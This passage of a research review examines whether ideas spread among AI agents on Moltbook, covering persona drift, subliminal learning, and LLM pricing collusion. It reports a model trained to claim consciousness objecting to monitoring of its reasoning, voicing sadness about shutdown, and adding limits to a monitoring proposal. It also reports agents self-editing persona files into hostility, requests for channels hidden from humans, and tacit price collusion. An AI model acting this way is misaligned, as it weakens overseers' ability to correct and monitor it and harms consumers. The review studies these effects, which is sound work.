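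The metaphors give agents more to write about than Lorb does. An agent that loses whatever it fails to save can say a lot about memory, and almost any post about backups can use the language of shells. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) calls Crustafarianism a viral template and describes it as religion-themed discussion of memory and identity. This fits the prediction that models favour ideas about their own condition better than it fits the idea that they favour the supernatural. Counting how many of the 153 posts mention Lorb and how many mention memory would help to distinguish between these explanations.

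### Tracing the viral themes

To estimate how many agents acted on their own, Li measured the regularity of their posting. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can interrupt it at any time. Li's measure was the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

A score of 0 means perfectly even gaps between posts. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. The data covered two weeks and 55,932 agents, but only 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

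Li then searched for the first post on each of six viral themes, checked its author's score and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by people |
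| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably started by people |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

No theme was traced to a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence because only four of the themes' first authors had been scored for autonomy. Since 15.3% of all scored authors looked autonomous, four picked at random would include none who did about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

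### What irregular timing can and cannot reveal

An agent can post irregularly without any human interference. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*). If it posts half the time, the coefficient is 0.71 and the agent counts as ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

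The shutdown could push even a perfectly regular agent into the human-influenced group. An agent that posts every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour shutdown and ten times after it, has 18 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a score of about 1.5. Li reports removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the one caused by the shutdown.

The heartbeat change on 5 February also fell within the two weeks. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five days would score 1.2, even though it followed its schedule exactly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a related problem among the 100 most active agents still running in March. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes, so they were clearly automated. Those actions include comments, which Li left out.

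The opposite error is just as possible. A person could write a persona file about the Church of Molt and leave the agent to promote it every four hours. The agent's timing would look autonomous even though the religion came from its owner. Li found no significant link between an agent's timing and either promotional content or the kind of account that owned it, and had no posts of known origin to check the method against.

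Li relies mainly on the shutdown as confirmation. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human control came back first. But in the same paper, Li explains a high rate of autonomous agents from 3 to 6 February by saying that they resumed before human operators did. Every agent had lost its login credentials, so agents with regular timing may also have needed a person to bring them back.

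The date of the restart is also doubtful. Li gives it as 3 February, which would make the shutdown 68 hours long instead of the stated 44. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) recorded comments linking 19,753 agents on 2 February, so Moltbook had probably reopened by then. If so, Li's "first six hours" fell roughly a day after the real restart.

The shares in the table could have fallen for other reasons. A novelty can fade without anyone withdrawing support, and a theme's share shrinks if agents post more about something else. Hostility to humans fell furthest, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, but that drop alone doesn't show who wrote the hostile posts.

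The evidence is firmer for some cases. The phrase "helped your human" was in Moltbook's own skill file, so agents didn't have to learn it from each other. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on the site. Li cites Crustafarianism's absurd humour and exact number of seats as signs of a human author, but a model can write that way too. Price and colleagues conclude that public records can't show how much of the religion came from human prompting. The security flaw makes this harder to determine, because a post from an agent's account wasn't necessarily written by the agent.

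### Did agents change one another?

Agents could have spread an idea by adopting it from each other, no matter who started it. Li, Li and Zhou tested for this in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first two weeks. They compared the posts' meanings numerically, much as Ko and Geiping did with debates.

The site's average topic settled within days and then hardly moved. Individual posts still varied widely, and new phrases kept replacing old ones. A stable average doesn't require agents to influence each other. If thousands of people each roll a die every day, the daily average stays near 3.5 even though nobody copies anyone else.

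Li and colleagues therefore also followed individual agents.

| Possible influence | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The site as a whole | The first and second halves of each agent's posts | Agents moved away from the site's average as often as toward it |
| Votes | An agent's next posts with its highest- and lowest-rated earlier ones | No clear difference from results with shuffled votes |
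| Other agents' posts | About 20 posts before and after an agent commented on another's post | No more movement toward that post than toward a random one from the same day |

The agents that posted the most changed the least. This suggests that their models and instructions largely determined what they wrote, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were gradually converting one another.

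These tests could have missed brief or rare influence. If commenting on a post changed only the agent's next post, raising its similarity by 0.2, the average over 20 posts would rise by 0.01. A few agents could also have changed a great deal without noticeably moving the average for thousands. Agents may also pick up ideas from posts they read but don't comment on, and the public data don't record such reading.

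Lasting influence also requires an agent to save something from what it reads. *When Agents Talk* lists a memory file among the files that give an agent continuity between sessions, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook agents have no memory across sessions. The accounts may differ because owners set up their agents differently. For example, one of the rule files in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* forbids an agent from saving or reading memories.

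Li and colleagues also looked for shared knowledge. They published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and five of those received comments that named a user or post. Only one received references to users or posts that existed, and those recommendations still differed. Agents that had been following the same leaders should have given more valid and consistent answers, although the low response rate means that most agents never answered.

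Replies were shallow in every dataset. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 85.6% of discussions nobody replied to a comment. They found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of the pairs they classified. Across four studies, agents returned about 1% to 4% of comments or other contacts, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks.

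Instructions may explain part of this. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for answering replies. Moltbook then made answering them the top priority, but over the next four days the share of discussions in which the original author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days is a short test, but the result gives no sign that the missing step alone had kept agents from replying.

Li's analysis of reply chains doesn't establish an attractor, because it measures length, and replies are often shorter than posts whatever their content. Posts from human-influenced authors averaged 119 words and those from autonomous authors averaged 67. Two replies down, the averages were 16 and 38 words. Li interprets this as human influence fading while both kinds of discussion converge, but the averages didn't meet, since the discussions that began with longer posts ended with shorter replies.

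### Institutions or keywords?

*Agents in the Wild* makes the strongest case that a society formed on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues report that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. Their keyword search of posts and comments found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion.

Keyword counts measure how often agents mention a rule, but they can't show whether agents follow it. In *Project Sid*, by contrast, researchers could check whether agents paid a tax. Repeated text also inflates keyword counts. In the same Moltbook data, 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. One message for creating CLAW tokens appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

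Almost half of the communities fell silent within an hour of their creation. One bot had reserved about 30% of them, and only a tenth of those reservations received a post. A community called "philosophy" or "governance" may therefore reflect one agent's decision to create a page rather than a group with members.

The best sign of a shared norm is how agents responded to posts that tried to manipulate them. Zhang and colleagues classified 7.5% of the responses as warnings or reports, but each model's safety training could produce these without any norm passing between agents. In 17% of the responses, agents treated the manipulative posts as philosophy worth discussing.

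People also remained closely involved. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can run at any hour. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered names, in 13.7% of agents. They conclude that the agents produced the content of social life with little of its structure. The keyword counts only show which subjects agents wrote about, so they aren't evidence that agents governed, traded or worshipped together.

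### Popular posts and popular ideas

Vote counts made the most dramatic ideas look more widely held among agents than they were. A post called "NUCLEAR WAR" had 730,718 upvotes in Zhang and colleagues' data, nearly 27 for every agent they observed. Another post included code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' later, larger dataset, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook may have corrected or removed the earlier totals.

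In the next three highest-scoring posts, accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan urged agents to awaken or break free. Li identified these accounts and a fourth, WinWard, as a likely bot farm. The four wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's first dataset, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator, although their comments are varied enough that several operators could have run them.

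Ordinary posts were much friendlier. Zhang and colleagues counted 13,644 posts favourable to humans and 646 hostile ones, a ratio of 21 to one. The top-ranked posts gave nearly the opposite impression of the agents' views.

News coverage also filtered which themes people heard about. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, describes reports that agents had asked for an encrypted channel where people couldn't observe them. The headline compares the reaction to an earlier scare about bots inventing a secret language. By Li's count, such talk never exceeded 0.75% of content in either period, so its fame reflects human readers' tastes more than the agents'.

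Even a genuine upvote or subscription is poor evidence that an agent has adopted an idea, because it takes almost no effort. A stricter measure would be whether the agent later raised the idea in an unrelated community without being prompted by its owner. For Crustafarianism, researchers could look for agents that kept mentioning Lorb weeks after their last visit to the church's page.

### When a common starting point looks like spread

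Agents can behave alike because they started with the same instructions. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 63.4% of posts were in one community, "general". Every example of how to post in Moltbook's instruction files used "general", so agents that had never read another agent's post would still have posted there. The concentration therefore need not be a convention that emerged through interaction, as in the naming game. Automated token messages enlarged "general" further, making up 64.1% of its posts.

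Growth in the number of agents can also make an idea seem to spread from one agent to another. The number of agents active each day rose from about 200 to more than 15,000 in early February. If 10% of them wrote about consciousness on any given day, regardless of what the others did, the number doing so would rise from about 20 to more than 1,500. A chart of those posts would look as if the topic were spreading, even though no agent had influenced another.

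Agents had reasons to write about consciousness without picking up the topic from each other. Moltbook's skill file suggested starting a discussion about "AI/agent life". Many agents may also have run on similar models. Only 1.5% named a model in their profiles, but 89% of those named Claude. Copies of several Claude models often discuss consciousness when they talk to each other outside a social network.

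AI and technology was the largest topic in 79.7% of the communities that Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed, including those for philosophy and security. The travel community contained no posts about travel. This is some evidence that agents return to their own condition even when the setting is unrelated to AI. But the agents' other instructions still mentioned AI, and a travel page gives an agent much less direction than a role such as running a bakery.

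Zerhoudi and colleagues also argue that the models cause the agents' uniform identities and flattering tone, because both persisted through six changes to Moltbook's instructions. But those changes dealt with things such as posting limits, spam and how often agents woke. None rewrote the agents' persona files, so those files could equally explain why the identities and tone persisted.

Unusual details are better evidence of transmission than common themes. Thousands of agents could start writing about memory independently, but they are unlikely to all invent a lobster god called Lorb. The 153 posts about Crustafarianism may therefore contain clearer evidence of copying than the far more numerous posts about consciousness. That evidence still wouldn't show whether agents copied the idea from each other, since an owner could read about Lorb in the news and add the name to a persona file.

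An experiment could test whether agents pick up a belief from posts or develop it because of what they have in common. Researchers would give several hundred agents the same model, persona file and checklist, then show a random half of them posts containing an invented name and a belief attached to it. The other half would see posts of the same length and tone about something else. If only the first group later used the name, the posts must have caused it. If both groups developed similar beliefs under different names, the cause would be something they already shared.

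## Can an idea that spreads among models change their values?

Even if Moltbook's agents had taken up one another's ideas, they might have talked about them without changing their values. Several experiments show that a model's behaviour can change in deeper ways than the topics it discusses. A conversation can move a model away from its usual character, a persona file strongly shapes what an agent writes, and a model trained on lists of numbers generated by another model can pick up a preference from it. But no published experiment appears to have followed an idea from one agent's posts to a lasting change in what other agents choose.

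### Three changes called drift

People use "drift" for changes in a running conversation, in an agent's stored files and in a model's weights. In each case, the agent may have a new subject to write about but the same values. To find out, researchers need to give it a choice in which acting on the idea means giving up something else. For example, if agents start telling one another that memory is sacred, researchers could ask one to free up disk space by deleting its old logs.

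| Where the change is | Only talk | A change of values |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent writes about sacred memory | It also refuses to delete the logs, at least until the conversation ends |
| Memory or persona file | The file mentions the belief | The agent refuses in later sessions too, and stops refusing if someone restores the old file |
| Weights | The retrained model can describe the belief | Fresh copies with no stored files refuse more often than copies trained on similar text without the belief |

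Only changes in files and weights can last long enough to count as value drift, but a conversation can still cause harm before it ends.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and hive. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The assistant axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it answers normally and when it plays a role.

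The researchers then pushed the models along this axis by changing their activations. A slight push away from the assistant made the models take on other identities more readily, and a stronger push made Llama and Gemma switch to mystical, poetic prose. This fits the suggestion that long conversations between models turn mystical because the models' trained character weakens, but Lu and colleagues didn't study conversations between copies of the same model.

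In one study, models talked with another model that played a human user. The study included 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away from it when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness.

The latest message mattered most. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In one example, Qwen played a broker who dealt in inside information and answered a series of unethical questions. After the user asked some ordinary how-to questions, Qwen's replies moved back into the assistant's range. In half of the runs, it then refused to help obtain a fake passport.

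A change of subject can therefore undo much of the shift. But two models discussing their inner lives may rarely change the subject, because each is responding to the other's latest message.

Models that had moved further from the assistant were also more likely to answer harmful questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance along the axis doesn't measure values. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon role led to many more harmful answers.

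To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used "activation capping", which sets a minimum position on the axis. If *h* is the model's activations, *v* the direction of the axis and *τ* the minimum, the new activations are:

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h*·*v* is the model's current position. Suppose the minimum is 5 and *v* has length 1. At position 7, the formula changes nothing. At position 3, it adds 2*v*, which raises the position to 5.

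Capping cut harmful answers to role-play requests by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, maths, emotional intelligence and following instructions. It also helped in longer conversations. Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but responded more cautiously to the same messages when capping was applied.

These experiments used simulated users and no frontier or reasoning models. Capping also requires access to a model's activations, so an agent's owner couldn't apply it to a model that a company runs on its own servers.

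### How much a persona file controls

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four agents differed from a default agent only in their persona file, SOUL.md. One of them, Explainer, averaged 261 words per post or comment, while Oracle averaged nine. Contrarian used about ten times as many phrases of disagreement per sentence as Oracle. Changing the model instead of the file affected length less, with averages from 92 to 216 words.

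The message that woke the four agents told them to follow the personality in their SOUL.md files, which probably strengthened the files' influence. The researchers also measured style rather than values. Oracle's file told it to speak rarely, and it wrote very little. This shows that Oracle followed its file, but not what it would do if the file conflicted with something else it favoured.

The paper connects these files to the inertia of Moltbook agents. If SOUL.md largely determines what an agent does, other agents will have little influence on it while the file stays the same, but a single edit to the file could change the agent's behavior a great deal.

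Agents have reportedly edited these files themselves. The paper cites Shambaugh (2026) for cases in which agents' personalities drifted after such edits and hostile behaviour emerged. The researchers therefore did not let their own agents change SOUL.md.

Such cases show that self-editing can be risky, but not that agents become hostile by interacting with one another. To establish that, investigators would need dated versions of the file, a record of what the agent read before each edit, and evidence that its owner hadn't asked for the change. They could then restore the old file to see whether the behaviour stopped.

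### A preference hidden in numbers

Training can change a model's values even when the training text never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

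In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with other preferences. Each student learned from 10,000 answers, and a control student learned from numbers generated by a teacher with no special preference. Asked about politicians, the Qwen 2.5 7B control student named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while a student whose teacher loved Trump named him in about 78%.

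The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish number lists written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

However, the effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, including when that animal was the elephant, dog or tiger. Chess moves also transmitted preferences less well than numbers did.

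*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation for how a student model can pick up a preference from another model's numbers. Telling a model to love owls shifts its activations in a particular direction. This shift makes the model favour owls when it discusses animals, and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student trained to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, along with the preference for owls. When the researchers reversed the shift in trained students, more than half of the preference disappeared.

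This also explains why the teacher and student usually need to share a base model. A different base model represents owls differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't make it prefer owls.

The effect also depends on the training method. Most of the experiments on open models used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One set of Qwen students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

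Developers who retrain all of a model's weights may therefore face less risk from this route. This is uncertain because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service adjusts the weights.

It is also unclear whether the students acquire a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the usual tests can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. Cloud and colleagues also studied teachers with harmful tendencies, which are closer to values. A stricter test of the owl preference would have students choose between, say, protecting an owl habitat and funding a cheaper project that does more good.

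### Ten generations of owls

A preference that passes to one student might still fade before it reaches many models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen 2.5 7B for each generation, using only numbers that the previous generation produced.

When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 55.6% in the first generation of students to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers. The preference persisted but weakened, whereas a strong attractor would have pulled later generations back toward owls. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would vanish or settle at a low level.

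Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers because those two produced many usable lists of numbers. Eight teachers all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their lists that were usable ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so many chains started from other teachers might have faded sooner.

Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. When the researchers added each student's shift to the original model, again without the system prompt, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers. An evaluator could therefore miss an acquired preference by testing a model under the wrong instructions. Testing for only one preference could also miss other changes, because students sometimes pick up traits related to their teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*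 (2026).

Agents on the web mostly exchange ordinary language rather than lists of numbers. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed between models with different architectures through ordinary language. If that result holds widely, a shared base model may matter less for the spread of traits through web text.

### When a model claims to be conscious

A fondness for owls is harmless, but models that talk to each other often discuss their own consciousness, which could affect how they respond to human control. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) used 600 short examples to train GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to claim consciousness and feelings. The trained model still described itself as an AI. They then tested it for 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention.

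The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. It also said that it wanted more autonomy and a lasting memory, and that it deserved moral consideration. Its answers about wanting a body did not clearly change. A control model trained to say it was running on a toaster behaved much as before, so learning just any odd claim about itself was not enough to cause these changes.

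The model's behaviour also changed somewhat. When a simulated colleague asked for help with a proposal to monitor AI reasoning, the model sometimes added limits to protect the privacy of that reasoning. It did so openly, and only when asked to contribute. The researchers didn't see it sabotage any tasks.

Training had weaker effects on Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than training it, so an idea in a persona file might change an agent's stated preferences without retraining. OpenClaw's SOUL.md template already includes "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

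A commenter on the study argued that the preferences weren't new. They asked the ordinary GPT-4.1 whether various kinds of treatment would be good or bad for a "conscious AI", and its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the trained model's preferences. This was only one answer to one prompt, but the explanation is plausible. Training may have left the model's moral views alone and changed whether it applied them to itself. If so, agents would only need to pass on the claim that they are conscious, and each model could infer the associated preferences from what it had already learned.

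Religious beliefs may be part of the same bundle. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of three small models so that they claimed to be conscious. The models' average score for belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale, and their score for supernatural beliefs rose from 1.20 to 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3. They also went from mostly denying life after death to mostly affirming it. These were survey answers, so they don't show how the models would act.

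Such training has mixed effects. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) rewarded five small models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness. Compared with copies trained in the opposite direction, these models did worse on a test of truthfulness but were better at resisting pressure to agree with the user.

In all three studies, researchers produced the change by training the models or altering their activations. None of the studies tested whether a model would start claiming to be conscious after reading what other models had written.

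### Ideas that people carry

People may be the most effective carriers of such ideas between models, because they can copy text from one service to another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that claimed to have awakened and had a quasi-religious interest in spirals, recursion and consciousness. Their users posted manifestos on Reddit, along with "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. They also shared "spores", collections of text for recreating a particular character. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models.

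Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. This is some evidence that the text can transmit the persona, but Lopez was looking for this result and reports no comparison with other mystical prompts.

The evidence of spread is weaker still. Lopez searched through hundreds or perhaps thousands of online accounts, mostly on Reddit, but does not say how many users came across a seed before their chatbot changed. The cases became common in early April 2025, mostly among users of GPT-4o, and Lopez suspects that an update OpenAI released on 27 March was the cause. If so, many users could have met similar characters because they were using the same model. Lopez is also unsure whether the personas share a coherent ideology or just similar themes.

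The comparison with parasites is open to question too. One commenter on Lopez's essay suggested that users might repost the texts out of misguided altruism, believing they were helping sentient beings. *Persona Parasitology* notes that the discussion so far has been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison would predict. One useful prediction is that if seeds spread the personas, new cases should follow contact with a seed. Cases caused by an update should instead appear at about the same time among people with no such contact.

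Truth Terminal, an account on X that Andy Ayrey set up in 2024, is a clearer case of an idea passing between models with human help. Ayrey had let copies of Claude 3 Opus talk to each other, and they produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme. He then trained another model on text that included the religion, and this model promoted it on X. In October 2024 someone created a cryptocurrency on the same theme. After the account endorsed the cryptocurrency, the coin's market value soon reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

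The religion spread from one model's output into another's weights, but Ayrey selected the text, trained the second model and gave it an audience. Buyers of the cryptocurrency also had a financial reason to repeat the joke, whether or not they found it appealing.

### Would retraining strengthen the idea?

If the spiral manifestos enter training data, they could in principle make the next model write more of them. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this feedback with seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. One was "bliss", a mystical and effusive style whose sample text includes "the Spiral sees all". They gave a model the trait, had it produce new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the process.

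The traits mostly faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. In the experiments with free-form documents, which most resembled web text, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. When a trait did grow under this kind of training, the writing usually became less coherent, and in one case the replies became almost entirely emoji.

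Bliss and a superstitious belief in luck grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model. In each round, they trained it to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. In some runs, the growth reached an extreme level. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this growth. The greater danger may therefore come from developers who keep updating one model to match users' preferences, especially if users like warm or mystical replies.

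Developers also filter their training data. Spiral texts should be fairly easy to catch, since they share unusual symbols and vocabulary. This filtering wouldn't catch a preference hidden in numbers, but such a preference seldom passes between models built on different base models.

Even an attractor that has reached a model's weights may be gone from a later version, as happened with spiritual bliss in Claude.

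## Can shared ideas and conventions help agents collude?

A shared idea can do harm without changing any agent's values. If rival sellers all expect one another to charge twice what their goods cost, customers may overpay even without an agreement between the sellers. Pricing agents built on language models often charge more than the competitive price, and one sentence in their instructions or notes can change their prices. But no published study appears to show a story spreading among agents by itself and then leading them to collude.

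### Who pays for the cooperation?

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes collusion as coordination "at the expense of market competitors, consumers, or society". Competitors collude explicitly when they exchange plans directly, and tacitly when they reach the same result without doing so, for example by watching each other's prices. Hidden communication between agents would make explicit and tacit collusion hard to tell apart.

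Useful and harmful cooperation can look the same, so we have to judge it by who is made worse off. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gives the example of agents that choose routes for self-driving cars and can reduce congestion for everyone on the road by cooperating. When agents that set prices for rival firms cooperate just as well, customers pay higher prices.

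### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate when they can't talk. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked just as well if both people had chosen it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, one that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too.

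Language models have their own focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the task was to match someone else's answer, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to pick options in the middle. More reasoning didn't help. Models from the same family matched one another more often, which suggests that rival firms could coordinate more easily if they used the same model than if they used different ones.

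A story or a precedent can also create a focal point. Suppose agents keep retelling a tale about two shopkeepers who prospered by charging twice their costs until one of them cut prices and ruined them both. Sellers who know the tale have a reason to expect each other to charge twice their costs, even though it doesn't change what any of them earns at any price. A convention about which firm serves which market could work the same way. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of two products to make divided the market between themselves without being told to.

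### A repeated pricing game

A simple game shows how a shared idea can help agents collude. Two sellers set prices each round, and each earns 10 if both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that round, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn 4 in every later round.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller cares about the future. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's, so that the round after next counts for *w*², and so on. The two choices are then worth:

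keeping the price high = 10 + 10*w* + 10*w*² + … = 10/(1 − *w*)

undercutting = 15 + 4*w* + 4*w*² + … = 15 + 4*w*/(1 − *w*)

Keeping the price high is at least as good if *w* is at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 4) = 5/11, or about 0.45.

| Weight on the next round | Value of keeping the price high | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| 5/11 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 51 |

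Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same threshold for a general market with two sellers. They also show that sellers must be more patient to sustain higher prices. Very patient sellers could therefore sustain many different prices, so they need a way to settle on one, such as the norm "charge twice your costs".

A norm can also define what counts as a breach. Without one, a seller might mistake a rival's end-of-season sale for a breach and start a price war, or overlook a real breach. Keppo and colleagues extend the calculation to sellers that detect breaches only with probability *d*. With the profits above, the minimum weight becomes 5/(5 + 6*d*). If sellers notice half of all breaches, they need a weight of at least 0.63. If a clear rule raised detection to 90%, a weight of 0.48 would be enough. Sellers with a weight of 0.55 could then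 collude with the rule but not without it.

No rule of this kind would help sellers whose weight is 0.3. Even with perfect detection, undercutting earns them more, so they would do best to ignore the tale of the two shopkeepers. To make such sellers collude, an idea would have to change their values and not just supply a convention, for instance by convincing them that undercutting is wrong whatever it earns.

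### How language models set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on pricing by language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits, but not the formula that determined demand. It could communicate with its rival only through prices, and it wrote plans and insights for its own use in the next round. The agents' instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

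Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. With costs of 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged 1.69 with the reminder about undercutting and were considerably higher with the warning about profitability, sometimes above the monopoly price.

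The agents learned nothing new from the reminder. Agents with either version said yes all 20 times when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting usually sells more. The wording apparently changed what the agents acted on, much as a story might.

Fish and colleagues tested this more directly by going back to early rounds and replacing an agent's notes with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, so that loss can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence that an idea in an agent's notes can affect its prices, but the researchers inserted the sentences themselves and measured only one pricing decision.

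The agents may have learned their caution about price wars from human writing. Fish and colleagues suggest that models could learn to price this way from public documents about antitrust law, including research papers like their own. If so, efforts to expose collusion could make it more common. Fish and colleagues couldn't test this idea, because researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular training documents.

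In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the warning about profitability. The average price was 1.79 and profits were 22% above the competitive level, so high prices were not limited to GPT-4.

### When is a high price collusion?

Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, for any outcome in which learning algorithms keep prices above the competitive level without people designing them to. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a stricter test. In the pricing game, high prices last because undercutting would hurt the seller that tried it. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original market.

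GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents that punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller concerned only with its next profit would have matched about 37% of it. But only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profits weren't significantly above the competitive level. These sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.

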